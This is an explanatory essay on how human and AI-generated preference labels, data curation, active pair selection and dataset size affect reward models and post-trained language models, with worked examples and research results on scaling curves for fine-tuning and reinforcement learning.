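When the researchers split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52 and 56 percent for every split, lower than with either source alone. They spent 95 to 99 percent of the money on human data, but synthetic pairs are so cheap that the 95 percent split still contained about 33,500 synthetic pairs and only 9,500 human ones.

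The choice of human data also mattered. All three models had lower win rates after training on SHP than before. Training on HH-RLHF gave better results than SHP but worse results than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from HH-RLHF.

### How far the budget result carries over

The experiment compares complete datasets, so it can't isolate the value of AI labels. The synthetic answers came from a model that could already follow instructions, and $100 buys thousands of them, enough to teach a base model how to answer at all, but only 76 human pairs. Olmo and Llama started with win rates near zero on summaries, and under the judge's instructions for that task, a summary had to be cleanly formatted to win. Part of the early advantage of synthetic data therefore probably comes from teaching basic skills that a working chat model would already have.

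An AI judge also graded the results, so the test may reward preferences that AI judges share. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one of them 72 percent of the time and with the other 76 percent, while the researchers agreed with each other 80 percent of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78 and 66 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 60 percent of the time. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of more than ten points. A preference for long answers probably doesn't explain the result, because models trained on synthetic data wrote much shorter answers than those trained on human data.

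The researchers trained small models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A stronger generator or judge could raise the best performance that synthetic data can reach, and using larger models or training all the parameters could change the budget at which human data matches synthetic data.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

The researchers suspect that results from synthetic data levelled off because every pair came from the same generator and the same judge, so each additional pair added less new information.

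A made-up example shows how a shared error can produce the same pattern. Suppose that people prefer the shorter of two good answers in 53 percent of pairs, and a developer wants to estimate this share. If annotators' errors are independent, an estimate from n labels is typically off by about 50/√n percentage points. Now suppose that an AI judge has a slight taste for length and prefers the shorter answer in only 48 percent of pairs. Its labels vary randomly as well, but they also share an error of 5 points:

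typical error = √(5² + 2,500/n)

The table uses prices of $1.30 for a human label and $0.01 for an AI label.

| Budget | Human labels | Typical error | AI labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | 10 | 15.8 points | 1,300 | 5.2 points |
| $130 | 100 | 5.0 points | 13,000 | 5.0 points |
| $1,300 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 130,000 | 5.0 points |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1,300,000 | 5.0 points |

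AI labels are far better value at first, but adding more soon stops helping. In this example, they also lead the developer to conclude wrongly that people slightly prefer longer answers, and more labels only increase the developer's confidence in that conclusion.

Human labels match the judge's accuracy after about 2,500/5² = 100 labels. If its bias were 1 point instead of 5, the judge would keep its advantage until 2,500 labels. The example favours human labels because it ignores the biases that annotators share. If they all leaned towards longer answers by 2 points, their error would never fall below 2 points.

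Developers can easily reduce position bias by showing the judge every pair in both orders. Length bias is harder to correct because the longer answer may really be better. The Georgia Tech researchers list verbosity among the known biases of AI judges, and when Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the loss on GPT-4's labels changed substantially. Judges may also favor answers written in their own style.

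Asking the same judge again doesn't reveal such biases. On average, 92 percent of Qwen's 32 votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority, so its judgments were stable, but people may still disagree with them.

Some shared errors come from a lack of ability. A judge that can't check a proof has to go by how convincing it looks, so it will tend to make the same mistake on every convincing but wrong proof. Recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, so a judge doesn't have to write better than the policy. But as the policy improves, the judge will miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

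### Judges that reason before scoring

Developers can raise the limit by using a better judge, for example one that uses more computation. A generative reward model writes an assessment of both answers before giving its verdict, whereas a conventional reward model outputs only a score.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Length Scaling* that earlier work showed longer reasoning makes verdicts considerably more reliable, but they argue that the kind of reasoning matters too. A model judges broadly by assessing the pair several times and merging the points into one assessment that covers, for example, accuracy, tone and clarity. It judges in depth by first solving the task itself and then checking a few points against its own solution. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 9,000 assessments, then used reinforcement learning on 21,000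 labelled pairs, rewarding the model when its verdict matched the label. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Assessments used in training | Subjective preferences | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Broad | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| In depth | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Broad for preferences, in depth for correctness | 72.6% | 78.7% |

Broad reasoning lowered accuracy on correctness by about five points compared with unstructured reasoning, so more thorough assessments don't always help.

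Under the benchmarks' own scoring, the best model averaged 79.4 percent, compared with 76.5 for a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024. Reinforcement learning contributed 4.3 points of the best model's average. The conventional model still scored higher on both versions of RewardBench, and its average was higher than those of all six existing generative models in the comparison, including a 16-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek (65.2) and one that first writes a rubric, or list of criteria (74.7). The models had different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also left out newer conventional models, such as those from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

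Two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, judged better than any of these, averaging 86.4 and 87.2 percent. The best available AI labels therefore get better as general models improve, and results from one judge may soon be out of date. Training a specialized judge still requires trustworthy labels, because the 21,000 labels used in reinforcement learning determined which verdicts were treated as correct.

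### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

Poor answers can still be useful if one answer in each pair is reliably better than the other. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from the difference between two answers (the delta) even when it could write a better answer than either.

They demonstrated this by counting bold headings in the answers of Llama-3.2-3B.

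| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the answers, so it used fewer headings, but DPO trained it to use more, until it made nearly every word a heading. In the same way, a judge's slight preference for formatting or length could become a serious fault in the policy.

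In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred, without using a judge. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an intermediate version of an openly documented chat model, and the roughly 271,000 prompts used to make that model's preference data. Two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, answered each prompt. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs with DPO raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original preference data gave 63.0, although that data had required answers from much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs, its labels differed from the size rule on about a fifth of them, and training on its labels gave 62.9.

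They explain the result with a simplified model, in which a classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions and its accuracy depends on how closely that direction matches the true one. A student whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one is right about 80 percent of the time. Two teachers with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 are right about 60 and 53 percent of the time, so imitating either would make the student worse. But training the student to prefer the first teacher's labels to the second's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the true direction, and any errors the teachers share cancel out. With so many dimensions, the remaining errors usually have little to do with the student's own, so a limited amount of training helps before they build up. If they reinforce the student's errors strongly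 enough, training is no longer guaranteed to help.

The gains from delta learning also level off. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55, but no further. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model even made it worse. The experiment shows that very cheap labels can match expensive ones, but it provides no evidence that more of them would improve the best results. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, code and following instructions, so the results may not carry over to matters of taste.

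### Repeated training on selected answers

AI labels make it possible to run a training loop without people. A model writes answers, a judge selects the best, the model trains on the selection, and the cycle starts again. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse an idealized version of this loop. In each round, the model writes a large number of candidates, and each candidate's chance of selection is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The model then learns to reproduce the selected answers perfectly, which gives:

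new probability = old probability × e^r / (average of e^r)

Suppose two kinds of answer start with equal shares and one has a reward that is higher by 1. The share of the higher-reward kind rises to 73 percent after one round, 88 percent after two and 99 percent after five. After t rounds, the model matches the best policy under a KL penalty with weight λ = 1/t, so each round weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Falahati and colleagues credit Ferbach and colleagues (2024) with showing that a single fixed reward eventually eliminates everything except the highest-scoring answers. Earlier work suggested that only fresh real data could prevent this.

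Falahati and colleagues prove that adding a second reward can also prevent it. Each selection uses the first reward with probability q and the second otherwise. If the two rewards favor sufficiently different answers, both kinds of answer remain, with shares close to q and 1 − q.

If the preferences are weak, however, the minority can lose most or all of its share. The table applies the formula to two kinds of answer, where each reward scores a different kind higher by a fixed amount. It shows the eventual share of the kind that the first reward scores higher.

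| Selections that use the first reward | Lead of 1 | Lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93% | 72% |
| 80% | 100% | 83% |

With a lead of 1, a minority that controls 30 percent of the selections keeps only 7 percent of the answers, and a minority that controls 20 percent keeps none.

An experiment with an image generator had a similar result. Falahati and colleagues measured how evenly its output covered ten classes, on a scale from 0 (one class only) to 2.3 (all equal). Retraining with one preference gave a score of 0.03, and two preferences weighted 30:70 gave only 0.04. Two equally weighted preferences gave 1.10, and five gave 1.69. They also rewarded GPT-2, a small language model, for producing text close to one of two target lengths. The lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart.

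The theory describes a developer who trains only on the model's own selected output. Adding new human data or keeping the model close to its starting point would slow the narrowing. Anthropic drew a different principle for each label, which resembles using several rewards, but many of its 16 principles were similar and one model applied them all. Even with several rewards, if the judges behind them all overlook the same mistake, the loop can preserve many different answers that contain it.

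## Combining human and AI labels, and choosing which pairs to keep

AI labels are cheap but repeat the judge model's mistakes, and human labels are too expensive to buy by the tens of millions. Developers can combine them by paying people to label a small number of pairs and using those labels to decide which AI labels to trust. Liu and colleagues did this for the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, collecting 40 million comparisons from public datasets and keeping 26 million.

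### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

The pairs came from more than 40 sources, and language models had written at least part of the text in over 99 percent of them. Just under a million went into a first stage that involved people. For each of these pairs, language models noted the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is, which qualities the user probably wants, and how to judge that particular pair.

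The first stage ran for eight rounds. In each round, annotators labelled some pairs by following rules for that type of task. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves. The researchers tested the current reward model on these human labels, then searched the pool for pairs resembling the ones it found difficult. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, the number of similar pairs to fetch was:

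8, if p ≤ 0.5

8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Eight similar pairs were added for each pair the reward model got wrong, but only one for a pair it got right with 95 percent confidence.

Several language models then labelled the fetched pairs. The prompt for each pair included up to eight similar pairs with their human labels as examples. Each model judged the pair several times, and the researchers combined the judgments across models. They trained the next reward model on these AI labels, so at this stage the human labels mainly helped to find weak spots and guide the language models.

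The second stage processed the remaining 39 million pairs without human involvement. It kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with the pair's existing label. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. As a further check, Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model only on human-verified labels. A pair passed this check if its label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the first-stage reward model.

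In a sample, people agreed with 86 percent of the labels that the two reward models kept and with 92 percent of those they reversed. When older public reward models were used as the filter, people agreed with 69 to 72 percent of the kept labels and 57 to 61 percent of the reversed ones.

The human part of this work was small. The team's reported pace and prices imply roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human judgements, costing $8,000 to $82,000. The final dataset has more than 200 pairs for every human judgement.

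### More pairs, with and without curation

Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small seed dataset brought no gain, and neither did pooling public datasets. A reward model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets averaged 68.9 percent over seven benchmarks, slightly less than the 69.4 percent for a model trained on the best single dataset.

The table shows the average benchmark score as the first stage added pairs. "Flipped" means the researchers also put rejected pairs back into the data with the preferred answer swapped.

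| Treatment of the pairs | Seed data | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| AI judges and reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, with flipped pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided curation | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with flipped pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Over the eight rounds, human-guided curation raised the score by 8 points and purely automatic curation by about 3. By the last round, adding pairs with flipped labels raised the score by 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. This makes sense, since flipping a label only helps if the filter correctly identified it as wrong. For the largest of the final models, adding flipped pairs from the 14 million discarded ones raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6. Liu and colleagues did not examine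 these pairs closely and warn that they may contain noise.

The table also gives context for the result that about 290,000 selected pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model. Those pairs had passed through filters that depended on human labels and on AI judgements of many other pairs. A developer who collected 290,000 comparisons without this filtering would probably not get the same result.

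The better reward models also produced better policies. Reinforcement learning with an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model raised a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's average score on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.4. Using the new 8-billion-parameter reward model instead raised it to 40.9. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 40.0 to 49.0 with the earlier reward model and to 52.3 with the new one.

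### What people added

Liu and colleagues tested each component separately only in the first round, because repeating the whole process for every variant would have taken too long. Curation by AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points over training on the seed data, a gain that could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the same baseline. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over AI judging without them.

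How the annotators worked made a large difference:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over seed data |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the description of the pair and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full rules, search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

People working without aids thus added hardly more than the AI judges. Each row is based on a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the choice of pairs could explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2.

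These scores are averages over benchmarks in which many questions have a checkable answer, and a search engine or a program that runs code is most useful for such questions. They don't measure how much the same aids would help with matters of taste. In a separate test, AI judges given human guidance and similar examples reproduced 93 percent of the team's human labels on objective pairs and 84 percent on subjective ones, compared with 81 and 76 percent for people without AI tools. However, the annotators who made those labels had used the full rules and tools, so the test favors methods that follow the same rules.

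The poor result for AI judges alone may also be out of date. The early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team added much stronger ones later. When all the project's judges voted together, they averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model without flipped pairs. Strong judges might need less human guidance, but Liu and colleagues could not afford to test the latest ones at scale.

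### Weighting pairs instead of discarding them

A filter either keeps a pair or drops it. Driss and colleagues instead keep every pair and give each one a weight, so that training minimizes the sum of weight × loss over all pairs. To find the weights, they need a small, trusted "target" set that represents what the reward model is for. They train with all weights at 1, measure the loss on the target set, and calculate how that loss would change if each training pair counted slightly more. Then they adjust:

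new weight = old weight − η × (change in target loss per unit of weight)

η sets the size of the step, and any weight that would become negative is set to 0. A pair that makes the reward model worse at its purpose therefore loses influence. The researchers repeat this many times, usually updating the weights after each tenth of a training run.

They used roughly 155,000 comparisons by Arena users, the 10,000 flagged ones, and a copy of the user comparisons relabelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's labels matched the users' on 68 percent of pairs.

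The method helped a lot when the reward model's intended use differed from its training data. One target set contained science, mathematics and coding pairs, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the answer. On held-out pairs of this type, a 500-million-parameter reward model trained on the user comparisons had a loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. Weighting the same comparisons lowered the loss to 0.557, an improvement over guessing about 4.5 times as large, but the weights depended on 6,796 trusted target pairs.

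A developer could also train on those trusted pairs directly. In a test with a base of about 33,000 user comparisons, training on most of the trusted pairs and reserving 250 to set the weights worked best at every budget.

Dropping pairs worked less well than weighting them. Driss and colleagues tried three established methods that estimate each pair's effect on the target loss and keep the highest-ranked pairs. The best method reached a loss of 0.619 by keeping 90 percent of the data, while weighting reached 0.578 in the same comparison. When they kept only 10 percent, all three methods had losses above 1, much worse than guessing. One of them had selected pairs in which the shorter answer won 81 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the full data, so the reward model may have learned to favor short answers.

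Weighting also made AI labels more useful. When every pair counted equally, adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human ones gave no improvement over the human labels alone. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source alone. In almost all the tests with bot data, weighting undid the damage.

Finding the weights takes many training runs, but a developer can do it on a small model. Driss and colleagues fitted a formula with 4,609 parameters that predicts a pair's weight from its text. The predicted weights improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, including on comparisons not used to fit the formula. The main risk is overfitting to the target set. With a target of 3,000 expert pairs, the first few adjustments improved the held-out loss, but later ones made it worse.

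A simple regression from the paper shows why more labels can't always replace this kind of choice. Suppose that an answer's true score is x₁, and that a second feature, x₂, is irrelevant. On a random half of the examples, the labeller adds a small error δ when x₂ is positive and subtracts it when x₂ is negative. If both features follow a standard normal distribution, a regression on unlimited data gives x₂ a weight of:

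½ × δ × average of |x₂| = δ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4δ

More labels from this labeller only confirm the wrong value. But a few correct labels can be enough to identify a clean part of the data, and a regression on that part approaches the right answer as the data grows. The proof assumes that a developer can check every possible subset of the data to find the best one, which is impossible with real datasets.

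### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

A developer can decide in advance which pairs people should label. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label. Labels with strong agreement were usually right. At the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model strongly disagreed, they reversed the label. People labelled the doubtful pairs ranked just above these.

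The next reward model trains on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and the process repeats. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, it raised accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 percent with human labels for 6 percent of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent with 7 percent. Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model:

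| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues think that their method beat full human labelling because it leaves out noisy pairs when training the reward model.

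Besides finding the doubtful pairs, the method repeats each human label several times in the training data, so that the AI labels don't outweigh it, and drops AI labels from the uncertain middle of the ranking. Five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0 to only 75.8 percent without these two steps, but to 87.7 percent with them.

The accuracies are surprisingly high. If people had disagreed as much as the researchers judging Reddit summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study, measured accuracy could not have exceeded about 84 percent. The labels in this test were therefore probably more consistent than ordinary individual judgements. With noisier labels, the AI's mistakes would be harder to identify, and a developer might need people to label more than 6 or 7 percent of the pairs.

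### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

Active selection goes further by choosing which two answers to compare. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues had 30 language models answer each prompt. A reward model gave each answer a score and a margin of uncertainty. One of their methods picked the pair with the largest plausible gap in scores, measured from the top of one answer's range to the bottom of the other's.

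Suppose three answers score 2 ± 0.5, 1 ± 2 and −1 ± 0.5. The first and third could differ by at most 4, but the second and third could differ by 4.5, so the method compares those two. This favors wide gaps while still testing answers whose scores are uncertain. Using labels from an AI judge, Melikidze and colleagues matched or beat conventional datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotations.

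*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends labeling near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the difference in scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.018 when one answer's score is 4 higher, so a label on the tie gives about 14 times as much information. But labels on wide gaps are more reliable, and DPO can learn from the contrast between a better and a worse answer even when the winner was obvious. The best pair to label therefore depends on how the developer will use it and on the budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) recommends one selection method when annotation is scarce and another when it is nearly unlimited.

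Selecting pairs sometimes works no better than picking them at random. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on their own latest answers. They selected prompts with uncertain answers and pairs with a wide gap in implied reward. This did not meaningfully improve win rate over random pairs, and each update took about 20 times as long. Selection did help stabilize one weak model, which lost much of its general ability in some of the runs with random pairs. The experiment tested only one selection method, and all the labels came from reward models or AI judges.

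Human labels may make selection even harder. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on simulated control tasks. When the labels came from real crowdworkers, no method did better with active selection than with random pairs.

Selection probably helps most when the available pairs differ greatly in value. Liu and colleagues had 40 million pairs of very mixed quality, and Melikidze and colleagues had answers from 30 models. A single model's answers to the same prompt are more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing among them.

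### Can a scaling law describe data whose quality changes?

A label adds little if the reward model already ranks the pair correctly, if the dataset contains a thousand similar pairs, or if the pair concerns a task the developer doesn't care about. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much useful data a developer has. This is also why a small safety dataset could beat one fourteen times its size in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

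A pair's value depends on what the reward model is used for. Driss and colleagues also used reward models to rank chatbots by quality, and measured how well the ranking matched the one from human votes, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.54 with equal weights, 0.57 with weights chosen to predict individual preferences, and 0.63 with weights chosen for the ranking itself.

Pretraining researchers can largely avoid this problem by training on random subsets of one collection, so the second billion tokens resemble the first. But when a developer curates comparisons, the next batch may be better or worse than the last.

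One solution would be to count effective pairs, D × q, where D is the number of pairs and q is their average value. If q stays constant, as it might with random label errors, the curve shifts sideways but keeps its slope. If a developer instead uses the best pairs first, and q falls in proportion to D^−s, the effective number grows as D^(1−s), and a power law with exponent β becomes one with exponent β(1 − s). With s = 0.5, a reward model that would gain one point of accuracy per doubling of pairs at constant quality gains only half a point.

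Data quality can also improve as the dataset grows. In the eight rounds of human-guided curation, the filter had more human labels to use each time, so later pairs may have been better than earlier ones. If so, a curve fitted to those rounds would look steeper than one for data of constant quality, and its exponent would depend on the filter as much as on the preferences. Counting effective pairs fails when all labels share the same errors, because no number of biased labels is equivalent to a smaller number of correct ones.

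A scaling law is still possible if the developer keeps the recipe fixed and varies only the size of a random sample from the finished dataset. Liu and colleagues come close to this by plotting benchmark scores against the share of their curated data used so far in training. They suggest that developers use the curve to estimate how many pairs they need, and stop paying for more when another million curated pairs raises the score by less than a threshold such as 0.3 points. But the curve can't predict what curating another 26 million pairs would add, since that depends on which pairs are left and how well the filter works on them.

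## Scaling other post-training data: demonstrations, prompts and checkable tasks

Developers also train models on demonstrations of good answers, on prompts without answers, and on tasks that a program or a list of criteria can score. Researchers have fitted a curve relating results to the amount of demonstration data, which resembles the pretraining curve, and another relating results to compute on tasks that a program can check. Both curves come mostly from tasks with fairly clear right answers, such as translation and mathematics.

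### Demonstrations

The best-known argument for small datasets is *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023). Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a chat model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, without any comparisons. They argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a few examples to learn how to present it.

A year later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization. They fitted the loss on held-out examples with:

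L(N, D) = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of demonstrations, and E is the floor on the loss. The table gives the exponents for training all of a model's parameters. The last two columns are calculated from these exponents and show how much of the loss above the floor a doubling removes.

| Task | Demonstrations | α | β | Doubling the demonstrations | Doubling the parameters |
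|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 100,000 to 4.5 million | 0.52 | 0.15 | 10% | 30% |
| English–Chinese translation | 1 million to 25 million | 0.34 | 0.14 | 9% | 21% |
| Summarization | 100,000 to 900,000 | 0.24 | 0.087 | 6% | 15% |

These fine-tuning curves are much flatter than the corrected Chinchilla fit, in which doubling the text removes 22 percent of the data term. Halving the loss above the floor would take about 100 times as many demonstrations for German translation and almost 3,000 times as many for summarization. With LoRA, doubling the demonstrations removes only 2 to 5 percent of the loss above the floor.

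The Chinchilla formula adds its two terms, so more data helps a small model as much as a large one. Here they are multiplied, so more data helps a larger model less. For German translation, doubling the demonstrations lowers the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model only a third as much as it does for a 1-billion-parameter model. The multiplied form predicted held-out results slightly better on average than the added form.

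These results are compatible with *LIMA*. A thousand examples may be enough to teach a model the format of a good answer, while performance on a narrow, well-defined task keeps improving with millions. Zhang and colleagues warn that their law may not carry over to creative tasks. They also found that training all the parameters usually made the models worse at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and that adding demonstrations often weakened this ability further.

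Later work has used the power law to decide how much data from each subject to include. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) fits one curve per subject and counts some of the data from other subjects towards each curve. Choosing individual examples is harder to scale. According to *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025), earlier research found that selection methods lose their advantage over random choice as the pool of examples or the number selected grows, and sometimes do worse.

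For demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning, repetition can be more useful than variety. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments that fixed the number of training updates and varied the number of different examples. For instance, 50,000 updates could cover 50,000 examples once or 5,000 examples ten times. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored better on contest mathematics and graduate-level science when trained on fewer examples for more passes.

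More data can still help when the budget is not fixed. In *VeriEvol* (2026), researchers from Tsinghua University and Tencent increased their demonstrations of visual mathematics problems from 10,000 to 250,000, and average accuracy rose from 35.4 to 54.7 percent. The gain of about four points per doubling is far more than reward models gained from most collections of comparisons. Part of it may come from longer training, since larger datasets usually also involve more updates.

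The demonstrations also have to suit the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 40,000 mathematics solutions, written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Gemma-3-12B got worse across all the other subjects they tested. Qwen3-14B, from the same family as the model that wrote the solutions, also got worse in many areas but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning.

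### Prompts without answers

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, so a developer can add training data by collecting prompts alone. This costs little, but the reward model has to score the answers correctly on every new prompt. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance improved their results by keeping the lowest-scoring 10 percent of 5 million extra prompts, but got noticeably worse results when they kept 20 or 50 percent.

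They conclude that good prompts are scarce. Their evidence fits another explanation at least as well, which is that the larger selections let in more prompts on which the reward was wrong. Training lasted longest where the reward was hardest to exploit:

| Source of the reward | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|
| A program that checks the answer, for example by running code | They rose throughout training |
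| A model that compares the answer with a known right one | After about 2,800 steps |
| A Bradley-Terry reward model, or a model that compares the answer with a best-of-N sample | After about 2,100 steps, followed by a decline |

Each source scored different tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, but it suggests that the number of useful prompts depends on the quality of the scoring.

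The policy's answers also became less varied throughout training. The algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same prompt, so learning slows as those answers become more alike. Shen and colleagues think the policy picks up crude differences between answers first, especially in creative writing and role-play, and then has trouble learning finer ones. Selecting prompts and training on code and mathematics first kept creative answers more varied than in the standard run.

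The improvement was modest. For a model of about 150 billion parameters, the average score on a difficult set of automatic tests rose from 34.0 to 35.4, and the overall score from human evaluators rose from 64.4 to 67.6. The researchers note that their reinforcement learning did only about as well as best-of-5 with the fine-tuned model.

With few prompts, adding more can help a lot. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 34.8, 46.4 and 61.2 percent after training with a reward model on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts. The largest set also got four times as many training iterations as the smallest, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more prompts from that of longer training. Nobody has fitted a curve that covers the range from these thousands of prompts to ByteDance's millions.

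### Compute curves for checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The policy writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the program runs tests.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) measuring how results improve with this kind of training. They fitted the share of held-out problems that the policy solves with an S-shaped curve:

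R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. As a made-up example, suppose R₀ is 30 percent, A is 60 percent, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The pass rate is 45 percent after 5,000 GPU-hours, 50 percent after 10,000, 54 percent after 20,000 and 56.7 percent after 40,000.

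Far beyond C_mid, the remaining gap to the ceiling is approximately:

A − R(C) ≈ (A − R₀) × (C_mid / C)^B

This is a power law, so the curve approaches its ceiling in the same way that pretraining loss approaches its floor.

The formula predicted large runs well. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000. The second half of the run followed the prediction closely. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, where the fit is unstable.

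The ceiling depends on the model and the training method. Computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, compared with a difference of only about 0.02 among three identical runs of the final method. Larger models, longer answers and larger batches also raised it. Most other choices mainly changed how fast the policy approached the ceiling. The paper includes problem selection among these, but in one test, dropping problems that the policy already solved at least 90 percent of the time raised the ceiling.

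It is hard to tell from the early part of a run where the ceiling lies, or whether the run is approaching one. Other projects, including Meta's Muse Spark, have described their gains with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the straight line and the S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both formulas fitted the early results almost perfectly. After step 200, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

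Cheng and colleagues also found that training narrowed the range of methods the policy uses, from an average of 3.24 distinct approaches per question to 2.66. In mathematics, the trained policy usually solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. When the model rarely succeeds to begin with, training can instead increase the share of problems solved at least once. On a planning task called BoxNet, that share rose from 34 to 51 percent.

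### More problems or more passes

The S-curve describes training on a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 problems and added compute by repeating them, so their formula can't predict how much another 50,000 problems would help. They leave a scaling law for the amount of data to future work.

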